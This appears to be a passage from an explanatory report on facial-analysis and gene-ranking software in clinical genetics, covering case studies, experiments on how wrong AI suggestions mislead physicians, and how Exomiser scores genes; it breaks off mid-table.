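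Geneticists who check the list after the consultation have already recorded their own findings, so anchoring mainly affects which test they choose. A narrow test for the wrong syndrome wastes time and money. Exome sequencing depends less on the first guess, but a physician who tells the laboratory that the child probably has a particular syndrome passes that bias on. Working conditions in Germany favour this later use. Many of the geneticists had no work smartphone and relied on a photographer and a desktop computer, and they also had to obtain separate consent for the upload. They saw these steps as obstacles, but the delay probably protects them a little from anchoring.

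When the program runs alongside sequencing, the geneticist can compare its facial ranking with a genomic one, ideally one that the laboratory produced without knowing the facial result. When the program runs after sequencing, the sequencing result can instead anchor how the geneticist reads the list. A geneticist who already favours a gene may be reassured to find its syndrome anywhere among the 30 suggestions, even if the program suggests that syndrome for most people.

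The geneticists also choose whose face to analyse. Eleven of the 15 said the patient's characteristics influenced the decision, and one would definitely use the program for anyone who looked noticeably unusual. This selection makes a top match more likely to be right than it would be among all children. But children whose features are too subtle for the geneticist to notice may never be analysed, although a second look could add most for them. Twelve of the 15 said time pressure affected their use, and one expected to use the program less when busy. That is mildly reassuring, since a hurried physician might instead have used it to replace a careful examination.

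Eight of the 15 named overtrust as a risk. They were asked about AI in genetics generally, so their answers don't show that they had seen colleagues trust Face2Gene too much. One geneticist with 22 years' experience said, "We would never make a diagnosis based on this alone without molecular correlation." This was one person's statement, but all the users combined the program with molecular testing. Requiring molecular correlation prevents a diagnosis based on a photograph alone, but it doesn't prevent a badly chosen test. It also offers little protection when sequencing finds a variant of uncertain significance in a gene whose syndrome is on the list. The variant then seems to fit the patient partly because the program listed the syndrome.

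### Cases in which the list changed the test

Rudy, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Software Changes Rare Disease Testing Strategy in Real Time*, collected 17 cases in which DeepGestalt changed a geneticist's decision about testing. The cases involved 19 patients, including a pair of siblings and a girl and her affected mother. They support using facial analysis when the clinician has limited experience of a disorder, when its features are atypical or overlap with those of other disorders, or when the patient's ancestry makes the features harder to recognise.

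Two of the series' authors have described cases of their own elsewhere. Omar Abdul-Rahman's patient, described in Smithsonian magazine's *This App Uses Facial Recognition Software to Help Identify Genetic Conditions*, was a boy with intellectual disability and a distinctive face who had tested negative for several suspected conditions. At the third follow-up visit, Abdul-Rahman began to suspect another condition, but he didn't want the family to pay for a further test without more support. When he opened the Face2Gene list, it suggested the same condition, so he ordered the test. It confirmed Mowat-Wilson syndrome, which typically involves seizures, heart disease and a small head. The match gave him enough confidence to act on his suspicion, and it could have done the same if he had been wrong.

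Lynne Bird used the list after sequencing, in a case that FDNA presents on its website. Her patient had intellectual disability, behaviour problems and some unusual facial features. The insurer refused to cover an exome, so Bird ordered a gene panel. It found two variants of uncertain significance (VUS), both in genes linked to intellectual disability, but the laboratory offered free testing of the parents for only one of them. Face2Gene's top match, with a very strong score, was KBG syndrome. One of the variants was in *ANKRD11*, the gene that causes KBG syndrome, so Bird chose that one for the parental testing. Neither parent carried it, so it appeared to be new in the child.

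Bird felt that she had solved the case, but the laboratory left the variant's classification unchanged because it couldn't confirm that the man it tested was the biological father. The parental result is evidence independent of the photograph. But the free offer did not cover the other variant, and a strong facial match to KBG syndrome can be wrong. *Evaluating Face2Gene as a Tool to Identify Cornelia de Lange Syndrome* includes a patient with Cornelia de Lange syndrome for whom the program ranked KBG syndrome first in photographs taken at different ages, so analyzing a new photograph would not have exposed the error. A wrong diagnosis is also hard to remove, especially when it follows an uncertain genetic result, as *From Misdiagnosis to Discovery* (2026) reports in the case of a girl who eventually received a different, ultra-rare diagnosis.

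In a Japanese case, the correct diagnosis was fourth on Face2Gene's list. Obara, Abe and Toyoshima (2023), in *Whole-Exome Sequencing Identified a Novel DYRK1A Variant in a Patient*, describe a man diagnosed with Cornelia de Lange syndrome at age four. At 22, he scored only 5 out of 19 on the clinical criteria for that syndrome, and his slender build, long fingers and friendly manner didn't fit it. The physicians entered his photograph and clinical features into Face2Gene, which listed Angelman syndrome, Witteveen-Kolk syndrome, Rubinstein-Taybi syndrome and a disorder of the gene *DYRK1A*, in that order.

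The physicians first tested for the chromosome 15 deletion that causes most cases of Angelman syndrome and didn't find it. They then sequenced the exomes of the patient, his parents and his sister. After they removed common, inherited and silent variants, 13 remained, and the best candidate was a new change in *DYRK1A* that cuts the protein short.

Obara and colleagues also compared the man's face with published descriptions of each syndrome. In their table, he had six of the seven facial features listed for the *DYRK1A* disorder and only one of the six listed for Angelman syndrome. His lower jaw was small, whereas Angelman syndrome tends to produce a prominent one. A clinician who made this comparison before testing would have had good reason to rank *DYRK1A* above Angelman syndrome, though it is easier to see which features matter once the diagnosis is known. The list helped cast doubt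 on an 18-year-old diagnosis, but it was probably not essential to the final one, because the exome analysis searched for new variants in all genes and would have found the *DYRK1A* variant anyway.

The same doubt applies to the 17 cases collected by Rudy and colleagues. They show that a facial shortlist can change a geneticist's choice of test, but not how often it does, because the series includes only cases in which it did. If geneticists opened 200 lists to find those 17 cases, the program changed about one decision in 12; if they opened 20,000, it changed about one in 1,200. The series also can't show how often a top match leads to a useless test, since physicians have little reason to publish those cases. One of its 16 authors, Nicole Fleischer, had also co-written the paper that introduced DeepGestalt.

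Changing the planned test helps most when the original plan would have missed the disease. For example, if Angelman syndrome appears on the list and the geneticist adds a methylation test to a plan that had only exome sequencing, the added test may find a case that the exome would have missed. For a disease that exome sequencing detects well, the suggestion may save only time or money. A fair trial would include every eligible patient in a clinic, record the planned test before anyone opened the list, and then count how many changes helped and how many didn't.

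*The point-of-care use of a facial phenotyping tool in the genetics clinic* (Marwaha, Chitayat and colleagues, 2021) compared Face2Gene's suggestions with confirmed diagnoses in an ordinary clinic at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. It reported a yield of 57%, or 82% excluding syndromes that the program didn't cover. These figures imply that about three in ten of the diagnosed patients had a syndrome that Face2Gene couldn't have suggested.

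### A facial match that further tests overturned

Published cases in which a geneticist correctly rejected the top match on examination alone are hard to find. They may not be rare in clinics, since a geneticist who dismisses a suggestion that doesn't fit has nothing to write up. The closest published example is the case of a girl whose physicians at first agreed with the program.

*The utility of DNA methylation signatures in directing genome sequencing workflow* (Marwaha, Costain and colleagues, 2022) describes a nine-year-old girl of Indian descent who didn't speak and had a small head, low muscle tone, poor growth and a history of severe feeding problems. Her high arched eyebrows, turned-out lower eyelids and prominent fingertip pads suggested Kabuki syndrome, and she met the international clinical criteria for it. Kabuki syndrome was also Face2Gene's top match, with a gestalt score of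 0.66, but tests of the two known Kabuki genes, *KMT2D* and *KDM6A*, were negative.

Her physicians still strongly suspected Kabuki syndrome, because conventional testing finds no cause in 20% to 30% of children with the clinical diagnosis, so they examined methylation across her genome. Kabuki syndrome leaves a characteristic methylation pattern in blood, and a computer model scores each sample from 0 to 1 by its resemblance to that pattern. People without the syndrome scored very low. The girl scored 0.4, and her pattern matched neither people with the syndrome nor people without it. The physicians then sequenced her genome along with her parents' and found a new, damaging variant in *CDK13*, which causes a different disorder with similar features. They dropped the diagnosis of Kabuki syndrome, which had been the program's top match.

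A boy in the same report shows why the negative gene tests weren't reason enough to do so. He too met the clinical criteria for Kabuki syndrome, but over many years a microarray, tests of both Kabuki genes and an exome found no cause. His methylation score was 0.7, which pointed to Kabuki syndrome. Genome sequencing then revealed a small duplication in *KDM6A*, inherited from his mother, a finding that mattered for future pregnancies. The original laboratory rechecked its result and found that the signal from that part of the gene had been just below the cut-off for reporting a duplication.

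| | Girl | Boy |
|---|---|---|
| Top match | Kabuki syndrome | Kabuki syndrome |
| Gestalt score | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| First tests of the Kabuki genes | Negative | Negative |
| Methylation score | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Final diagnosis | CDK13-related disorder | Kabuki syndrome |

A physician who ruled out Kabuki syndrome after the first gene tests would have been right about the girl but wrong about the boy. The gestalt score would not have helped, because the girl's incorrect match scored higher than the boy's correct one. Her case is a clear exception to the rule, repeated in the 2022 report, that a score above 0.5 is highly indicative of a genuine match. Methylation testing gave the physicians the evidence they needed, independent of both the face and the first gene tests.

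Her case also shows a limit of the program's excellent record with Kabuki syndrome, which doesn't measure how often people with a look-alike disorder get Kabuki as their top match.

### Training and experience

In the United States, many genetics professionals use facial analysis with little training in it. Berkstresser and colleagues surveyed 215 people between October 2023 and June 2024 for *Artificial intelligence in clinical genetics: current practice and attitudes among the clinical genetics workforce* (2025). The respondents included 83 genetic counsellors, 54 medical geneticists and 61 counselling students. Of the clinicians, 55% had used a facial diagnostic program. About 64% of all respondents reported no formal training in AI, though Rebekah Waikel, a co-author of the survey, puts this figure at 76% in *Perspectives on the Current and Future State of Artificial Intelligence*.

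Some clinicians didn't realise they were using AI. At the start of the survey, 52% said they never used it in the clinic, but only 24% still said so after reading short descriptions of common applications. A physician who doesn't know that software ranked the genes on a laboratory report is unlikely to ask how reliable the ranking is.

In the same survey, about 83% of respondents said they lacked sufficient knowledge of AI in medical genetics, yet 71% agreed that AI provides reliable outputs, so at least half held both views. Among counsellors, 85% considered the outputs reliable, compared with 52% of medical geneticists, who were also less likely to say they lacked knowledge. The question covered AI in general, so it measured attitudes rather than responses to a particular shortlist. Attitudes may also have changed since 2024. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Chatbots in Genetic Counseling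 Practice* (Daley, Griswold and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76.5% of 217 counsellors and students used general chatbots outside clinical settings.

Trainees probably gain most from a facial shortlist, because more of the names on it are new to them. One of the German interviewees, a resident with two years' experience, made this point and said that experienced colleagues already have their own ideas, which Face2Gene might support. Five of the six residents whom Wenderott and colleagues interviewed used the program routinely, compared with five of the nine senior physicians. The least experienced resident, with less than a year in the job, used it for every child. However, one senior physician also used it for every patient, and these numbers are far too small to establish a pattern.

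The list is useful to trainees because they know less about the syndromes, but this also makes its suggestions harder for them to reject. To doubt Angelman syndrome in Lena's case, a physician has to know that head growth usually slows in that syndrome. A trainee can look up a description, but much of it will seem to fit because the program chose the syndrome for its resemblance to the child's face. The evidence against a syndrome is often a missing feature, and the trainee also needs to know how often patients with the syndrome lack that feature. An experienced geneticist may remember a dozen patients with the syndrome to compare with the child.

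Experience helps less with disorders the physician has rarely seen. Bird was a specialist and a long-time user of Face2Gene, but she said she had seen only two patients with KBG syndrome, and she thought the computer could recognize it better than she could. For that syndrome, she could judge a match little better than a trainee could. Even wide experience may not be enough to distinguish *CDK13*-related disorder from Kabuki syndrome, since Marwaha, Costain and colleagues believe most experts would struggle to do so by face alone.

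Reiter and colleagues suggest that D-Score, used with caution, could help clinicians with limited experience decide whom to refer. This is an easier decision than a diagnosis because a mistaken referral takes up an appointment, and the specialist who sees the child can correct the mistake.

Teachers can also use the program to build the skill that trainees lack. Pedro Sanchez, a geneticist in Los Angeles who spoke to Smithsonian magazine, shows students an image when he teaches a condition and has them describe the face in precise medical terms. A supervisor could ask trainees to describe each new patient the same way before they open the list, and then ask which of the recorded findings the top match does not explain. Much depends on the supervisor, however. The resident who found Face2Gene most useful early in a career also said that colleagues' differing enthusiasm for such tools affects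 how people use them and sometimes how they interpret the results.

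## Experiments in which doctors were shown wrong AI suggestions

Eight of the 15 German geneticists interviewed named overtrust as a risk. Unlike interviews, experiments can measure how often a wrong suggestion turns a correct diagnosis into an incorrect one, because the researchers know every correct answer and decide which suggestions will be wrong. In the experiment closest to everyday facial analysis, from 2025, geneticists named the syndrome in a photograph, saw a program's prediction and then could change their answer.

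### Thirty-one geneticists and eighteen faces

Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, used their own neural network rather than Face2Gene. It sorts a face into one of six categories: Angelman, Kabuki, Noonan or Williams syndrome, 22q11.2 deletion syndrome (a missing piece of chromosome 22), or unaffected. They invited 124 medical geneticists and analysed the answers of 31, most of whom had more than ten years of clinical experience.

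Each geneticist saw 18 photographs of children, three from each category. They chose a category for each face and rated their confidence from −2 to +2. They then saw the face again beside the program's probability for each category, and gave a second answer. Eighteen geneticists saw only the probabilities. The other 13 also saw explanation maps, which mark the parts of the face that most influenced the prediction. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the program was right about two faces and wrong about one in each category.

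Each pair of answers scored +1 if it went from wrong to right, −1 if it went from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the child has Kabuki syndrome. A geneticist who first answers Kabuki and then switches to 22q11.2 deletion scores −1, while one who switches from Noonan to Williams scores 0, because both answers are wrong. The average score is therefore the net change in accuracy, and +0.190 means 19 more correct answers per 100.

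| Average change after seeing the prediction | Probabilities only | Probabilities and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, program right | +0.190 | +0.146 |
| Accuracy, program wrong | −0.213 | −0.205 |
| Accuracy, all faces | +0.056 | +0.031 |
| Confidence, program right | +0.296 | +0.409 |
| Confidence, program wrong | −0.056 | −0.154 |

For a typical geneticist who saw only the probabilities, the 12 correct predictions added about 2.3 correct answers and the six wrong ones removed about 1.3, a net gain of one face in 18. The loss of 0.213 means that the wrong predictions changed at least 21 answers in 100 from right to wrong, and more if some geneticists corrected a mistake after seeing a wrong prediction.

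When the program was wrong, accuracy in the probabilities-only group fell by 21 percentage points, but average confidence fell by only 0.056 on a scale four points wide. That average may hide opposite changes, since geneticists who switched answers could have become more confident while those who kept theirs became less so. Still, a physician who relies on doubt to prompt a second look would often not have taken one. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the correct diagnosis in 62.5% of cases when their software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, and their confidence also did not follow the software's accuracy.

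Sümer and colleagues also had two clinicians divide the faces into nine with obvious features and nine with subtle ones. The probabilities alone raised accuracy by 0.136 on the obvious faces but lowered it by 0.023 on the subtle ones. In the group with maps, accuracy on the subtle faces fell by 0.083. The program therefore did not help with the faces for which a geneticist would most want a second opinion, probably because it made more errors on them. If it was right about eight of the nine obvious faces and four of the nine subtle ones, the average gains and losses in the table would produce similar figures.

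### How accurate a program has to be

A program that is right often enough will help on average, even if it sometimes misleads. The results for the probabilities-only group give a rough estimate of how often that is. Let p be the share of faces on which the program is right. The average change in a geneticist's accuracy is then

0.190p − 0.213(1 − p).

The program helps when 0.190p is greater than 0.213(1 − p), which means p must be above 0.213/(0.190 + 0.213), or about 53%. In the experiment p was two thirds, so 0.190p − 0.213(1 − p) comes to +0.056, the same as the measured change over all faces. For the group with maps, p must be above about 58%.

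These are estimates from very little data. The geneticists differed so much from one another that the break-even point for the probabilities-only group could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. That range does not include the uncertainty from estimating the loss with only six wrong predictions.

GestaltMatcher's first suggestion is correct less than 53% of the time, even for disorders in its training set. But it chooses among 710 disorders, and a geneticist choosing among 710 would also be right much less often than one choosing among six. Its low accuracy therefore doesn't show that it makes geneticists less accurate. How accurate an AI must be to help more than it hurts depends on how accurate the doctor is without it.

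Suppose a doctor always adopts the program's answer, and the doctor's own first answer is right a fraction a of the time, whether or not the program is right. Adopting the program's answer raises the doctor's accuracy by 1 − a in cases where the program is right, because every wrong first answer becomes right, and lowers it by a in cases where the program is wrong. If the program is right a fraction p of the time, gains and losses balance when p(1 − a) = (1 − p)a, which simplifies to p = a. A geneticist who can diagnose 80% of the faces unaided would therefore need a program that is right more than 80% of the time to benefit, while a paediatrician who can diagnose 20% would benefit from one that is right 30% of the time.

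A less accurate program can still help doctors who choose when to follow it. Suppose the geneticist with 80% accuracy accepts nine in ten correct suggestions when their own answer was wrong, but gives up a right answer for only two in ten wrong suggestions. The gain per correct suggestion is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the loss per wrong one is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the break-even point falls to 47%. It falls further as doctors get better at rejecting wrong suggestions.

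The 53% also rests on the assumption that geneticists would keep switching at the same rate if the program became more or less accurate. But someone who learns that a program is right 95% of the time will probably follow it more often, which increases both the gain from its correct answers and the loss from its wrong ones.

The calculation also gives equal weight to losing a correct diagnosis and gaining one. If a loss does twice as much harm as a gain does good, the break-even point rises to about 69%. That could be true when the correct diagnosis is a treatable disease that the physician had already thought of.

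Everyone in the photographs either had one of the five syndromes or was unaffected, so the correct answer was always among the six choices. For a child with creatine deficiency, like Lena, none of the choices would have been correct. Five of every six children in the experiment had a syndrome, whereas nearly all children seen in general paediatrics would be unaffected.

The assumption most likely to fail in a clinic is that the face is the only evidence. Sümer and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had to decide even when they would normally have sought more information. A geneticist who can take a history, examine the patient and order laboratory tests can recover from a wrong prediction, so the loss should be smaller than 0.213. But the gain from a correct prediction may also be smaller, because exome sequencing would have found many of the same diagnoses. The break-even point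 in a clinic could therefore be higher or lower than 53%, and nobody can calculate it from photographs alone.

### Whether explanations help doctors catch errors

Doctors might be able to tell a program's good answers from its bad ones if they could see why it gave them. Sümer and colleagues tested two kinds of display. One, a saliency map, traces the prediction back through the network's layers and highlights the pixels that contributed most. The other adds up those contributions for the eyes, the nose and the mouth.

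The maps made no measurable difference to accuracy. Correct predictions improved accuracy slightly less among geneticists who saw the maps than among those who didn't, a gap small enough to be chance, and wrong predictions reduced it by almost the same amount in both groups. But confidence rose more among those who saw the maps when the program was right, and fell more when it was wrong. Sümer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the maps made people more critical. In a clinic, lower confidence might lead a geneticist to order another test, which would be a benefit. However, only 13 people were in the group that saw the maps, so the difference in confidence could also be chance.

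One photograph showed a child with Kabuki syndrome, but the program gave 22q11.2 deletion syndrome a probability of 89.5%. Accuracy fell in both groups, and more so among those who saw the map. The map highlighted the eyebrows, which often have a characteristic shape in Kabuki syndrome, so it could have helped clinicians reach the right diagnosis. An expert on the research team suggested that many clinicians don't know this sign, and that the highlighted eyebrows may have distracted them or made them doubt Kabuki syndrome. The expert also thought that the child's nose resembled the nose in 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, which may be why both the program and the geneticists went wrong.

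The map worked better for a child with Noonan syndrome whom the program had classified correctly. It emphasised the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign, and the group with maps improved more than the other group. In both cases the map showed which part of the face had influenced the classification, but geneticists had to use their own knowledge of the syndrome to judge whether the program had interpreted that part correctly.

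A map that highlights unexpected parts of a face is also weak evidence that the AI's prediction is wrong. The eye-tracking study *Human and computer attention in assessing genetic conditions* found that people look at very different parts of a face from those that a neural network weights most heavily. Geneticists who distrusted every map that highlighted regions they didn't expect would therefore reject many correct predictions.

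On a scale from −2 to +2, participants who saw the saliency maps rated them at −0.44 on average, compared with 0.54 for the probabilities, and more than a third gave the maps the lowest possible score. Two said they hadn't known how to use the tools, despite a tutorial. Finding a map useful correlated weakly (0.15) with improving one's answer, but people may rate a map more highly when it supports a change they have already decided to make.

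Written explanations may work better, because a physician can check a stated reason against the patient. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Radiologists given the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. Those given the ranked list scored only 2.5 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

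The formats also differed in how often radiologists adopted a wrong answer. When the top diagnosis in the ranked list was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was correct. With a single wrong diagnosis the figure was 25% to 31%, and with wrong step-by-step reasoning it was 30%. The result is uncomfortable for clinical genetics because syndrome shortlists are also ranked lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses outside it.

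The comparison is not entirely fair, because the format also changed how often the advice was right. GPT-4's answer was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, but the top entry on its ranked list was right in only 65%. In cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list, so there is little evidence that the reasoning itself made them more accurate. The very high rate of agreement with wrong top entries still deserves attention, and a follow-up could test it by showing the same wrong diagnosis in every format. Researchers could also test evidence that physicians can look up, such as the citations that DeepRare, a program for diagnosing rare diseases, attaches to its suggestions.

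### Training, experience and warnings

Most of the genetics professionals in the American survey had no formal training in AI, so training is an obvious remedy to try. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

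Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the altered set, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases contained planted errors, so the gap on those cases was about 28 points if the two groups did equally well on the rest. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with altered advice. Physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

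A 20-hour course therefore doesn't fully protect physicians from wrong AI suggestions. It may still help, but the trial couldn't measure its effect because every participant had taken it. No group worked without AI either, so the physicians given altered advice may have done better or worse than they would have alone.

Clinical experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

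Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a milder effect among 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts worked alone first and repeated the task with AI advice at least two weeks later. Their accuracy improved overall with the advice, but they abandoned correct first estimates after inaccurate advice at a rate of about 7%. More experienced experts relied less on the advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Physicians in a busy clinic might therefore be misled no more often but make larger errors, although the finding about error size may not apply to naming a syndrome, which is either right or wrong.

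Most of the geneticists Sümer and colleagues tested had over ten years of experience, but their scores still fell by 21 points when the AI's predictions were wrong. General experience may matter less in genetics than in mammography, because radiologists who read mammograms see the same few findings thousands of times, while even senior geneticists rarely see some syndromes.

A more promising approach is to warn the physician about the specific case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated the planted-error design with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. This time everyone received errors in three of the six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating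 was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The improvement could come from the general accuracy figure, the traffic light or both. The traffic light seems more likely, because only it distinguishes good recommendations from bad ones. But the researchers had inserted the errors by hand, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. In real use, however, Face2Gene's two algorithms tend to make the same mistakes, so a traffic light based on their agreement would often be green when both were wrong. In genetics, a better warning would use a different kind of evidence.

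### Whether the doctor should answer first

Every geneticist in the experiment by Sümer and colleagues wrote down a diagnosis before opening the AI's shortlist, and many still abandoned correct answers. This safeguard takes little effort, but it is clearly not enough by itself. It may have reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but the experiment can't show by how much, because no group saw the shortlist first.

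*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* compared people who made their own judgment before seeing AI advice with people who saw the advice first. Those who judged first were less likely to be misled. However, the participants were trainee teachers working through classroom scenarios, and a physician's knowledge of a patient is a different kind of knowledge.

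Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing doctors the AI's diagnoses before and after they gave their own. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a collaborator. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses before the physicians answered. In the other, the physicians answered using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The system also produced a table showing where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with comments for and against each diagnosis.

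| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Overall scores did not differ significantly between the two orders, though the trial was too small to detect a difference of a few points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient.

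This trial had too few cases in which the AI was wrong to test whether answering first protects physicians, so its result does not contradict the advice to do so. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their AI alone scored 12 points higher than physicians with ordinary references. When advice is that good, a physician who anchors on it will usually improve. The trial does show that answering first can have a drawback, since physicians who have committed to an answer may hold on to it when the AI has a better one. In genetics, that could mean rejecting a correct but unfamiliar syndrome.

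The trial also offers some evidence about harm. In the physician-first group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Eleven of the 12 drops were by a single point on a four-point scale. This comparison is a good measure of what the AI changed because it uses the same physicians' scores before and after.

Everett and colleagues also noticed a problem with their physician-first arrangement. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but it could see the physician's answers, which the researchers had told it to disregard. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A physician may take this agreement for confirmation, although the AI has partly repeated what the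 physician told it.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how clinicians' reasoning changed the diagnoses listed by eight language models, in 21 configurations, for 61 difficult published cases. When the models were given an expert's reasoning that included the correct diagnosis, they listed that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, partly because they repeated what they had been given. When the reasoning lacked the correct diagnosis, they listed it 5.4 points less often.

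GPT-4o lost 29.8 points of accuracy after seeing the misleading reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro, with its reasoning set to high, lost none. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the misleading recommendations that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro on that setting. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain restored much of the lost accuracy in the three newer models on which the researchers tried it.

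It is therefore probably best for the physician to write down a diagnosis and withhold it from the AI until the AI has answered. A program that analyses only a photograph never sees the physician's opinion, but a language model that reads the clinic letter requires more care. If Lena's letter says "features suggestive of Angelman syndrome", a model that ranks Angelman syndrome first may be repeating the letter. A physician can avoid this by giving the model the findings, including the normal head growth, without the suspected diagnosis.

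### What changes when the doctor can question the patient

Nearly all of these experiments gave the doctor a fixed set of facts. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians had to find the facts themselves. In 260 consultations with simulated patients, they asked their own questions and requested physical examinations, but not laboratory tests or scans. In some consultations, an AI assistant followed the conversation and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was among the physician's top three in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

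The assistant also ran when physicians couldn't see its suggestions, which allowed a comparison that most experiments lack. When its suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. The study was small, so the 17-point difference could be due to chance. The 38.8% figure shows that doctors and software often make the same mistake independently, presumably because the same symptoms mislead both.

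The radiologists who gave the same diagnosis as a wrong top entry in 63% to 80% of cases might have made many of those errors without any advice. Sümer and colleagues avoided this problem by recording each geneticist's answer before showing the prediction, so their loss of 0.213 reflects only answers that changed. Because a physician and an AI can independently make the same mistake, a shortlist that confirms the physician's first impression is weaker evidence than it seems, particularly when the patient's most striking feature is common to several diseases.

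Being able to take a history didn't obviously protect these physicians. A history helps only if the doctor asks the question that would expose the error, and a list on the screen can influence what the doctor asks.

Error rates also matter for vigilance. A malfunction is especially hard to detect when a system has previously worked without fault, according to *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. In many of the experiments, between a third and a half of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. That is not far from the real error rate of a facial top match across hundreds of syndromes, so the experiments are fairly realistic for ordinary use of Face2Gene. They are less realistic for Kabuki syndrome, which GestaltMatcher seldom misses. A geneticist who has seen GestaltMatcher correctly identify many Kabuki patients in a row may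 be less alert when the next child has a *CDK13*-related disorder.

The largest difference between these experiments and clinical genetics is that a geneticist's answer is usually a reason to order a test. If Lena's paediatrician first suspected a metabolic disease and then switched to Angelman syndrome because of the shortlist, the switch would score −1 under the system used by Sümer and colleagues. In the clinic, the switch led to a methylation test, and the normal result put the diagnosis in doubt again. The mistake would have been much worse for Lena if the paediatrician had ruled out metabolic tests at the same time.

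## Exomiser and the patient with two genetic diseases

After Lena's methylation test came back normal, the search moved from her face to her DNA. Exomiser, a free program that many laboratories use, produces a shortlist of genes by combining a patient's variants with their HPO terms. Its top match can be wrong, as Face2Gene's can. It can also be a disease the patient really has but that explains only some of their problems, and physicians have less reason to question a match like that.

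### How Exomiser ranks genes

Exomiser needs a file of the patient's variants, a family tree and a list of HPO terms. Genomics England, the government-owned company behind Britain's national sequencing programme, runs every rare-disease case through it. According to the company's technical guide, *Exomiser*, the program first discards poor-quality variants and those outside the protein-coding regions. It then discards variants too common to cause a rare disease. The limit is a frequency of 0.1% in each reference database, or 2% when the patient has two different variants in the same gene, because healthy carriers of a recessive disease can be fairly common. The remaining variants must also fit a pattern of inheritance in the family.

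Each remaining variant gets a variant score from 0 to 1. Rarer variants score higher, and so do those that software predicts will damage the protein. A gene gets the score of its highest-scoring variant, or the average of its top two if the disease is recessive.

Exomiser separately gives each gene a phenotype score from 0 to 1. It compares the patient's HPO terms with the human diseases linked to that gene, with the features of mice and zebrafish that have a faulty version of it, and with the diseases linked to genes whose proteins interact with its protein. Related terms count as partial matches. Exomiser uses the highest score from these comparisons, so a physician should check which comparison produced a high score, because a match with mice is weaker evidence than a match with human patients.

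The program then uses logistic regression to combine the variant score V and the phenotype score P. The combined score is 1/(1 + e^−(a + bV + cP)), where a, b and c are fixed weights. The program sorts the genes by this score.

Suppose Lena's paediatrician codes her developmental delay, seizures and unsteady walk but forgets her low muscle tone. The table uses invented numbers and a simplified phenotype score, the average of how well each term matches the disease. Both genes have a variant score of 0.9. For *GAMT*, that is the average of 1.0 for the pathogenic variant and 0.8 for the VUS. The weights are a = −9, b = 6 and c = 6.

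| | Epilepsy gene | *GAMT* |
|---|---|---|
| Match for developmental delay | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Match for seizures | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Match for unsteady walk | 0.8 | 0.6 |
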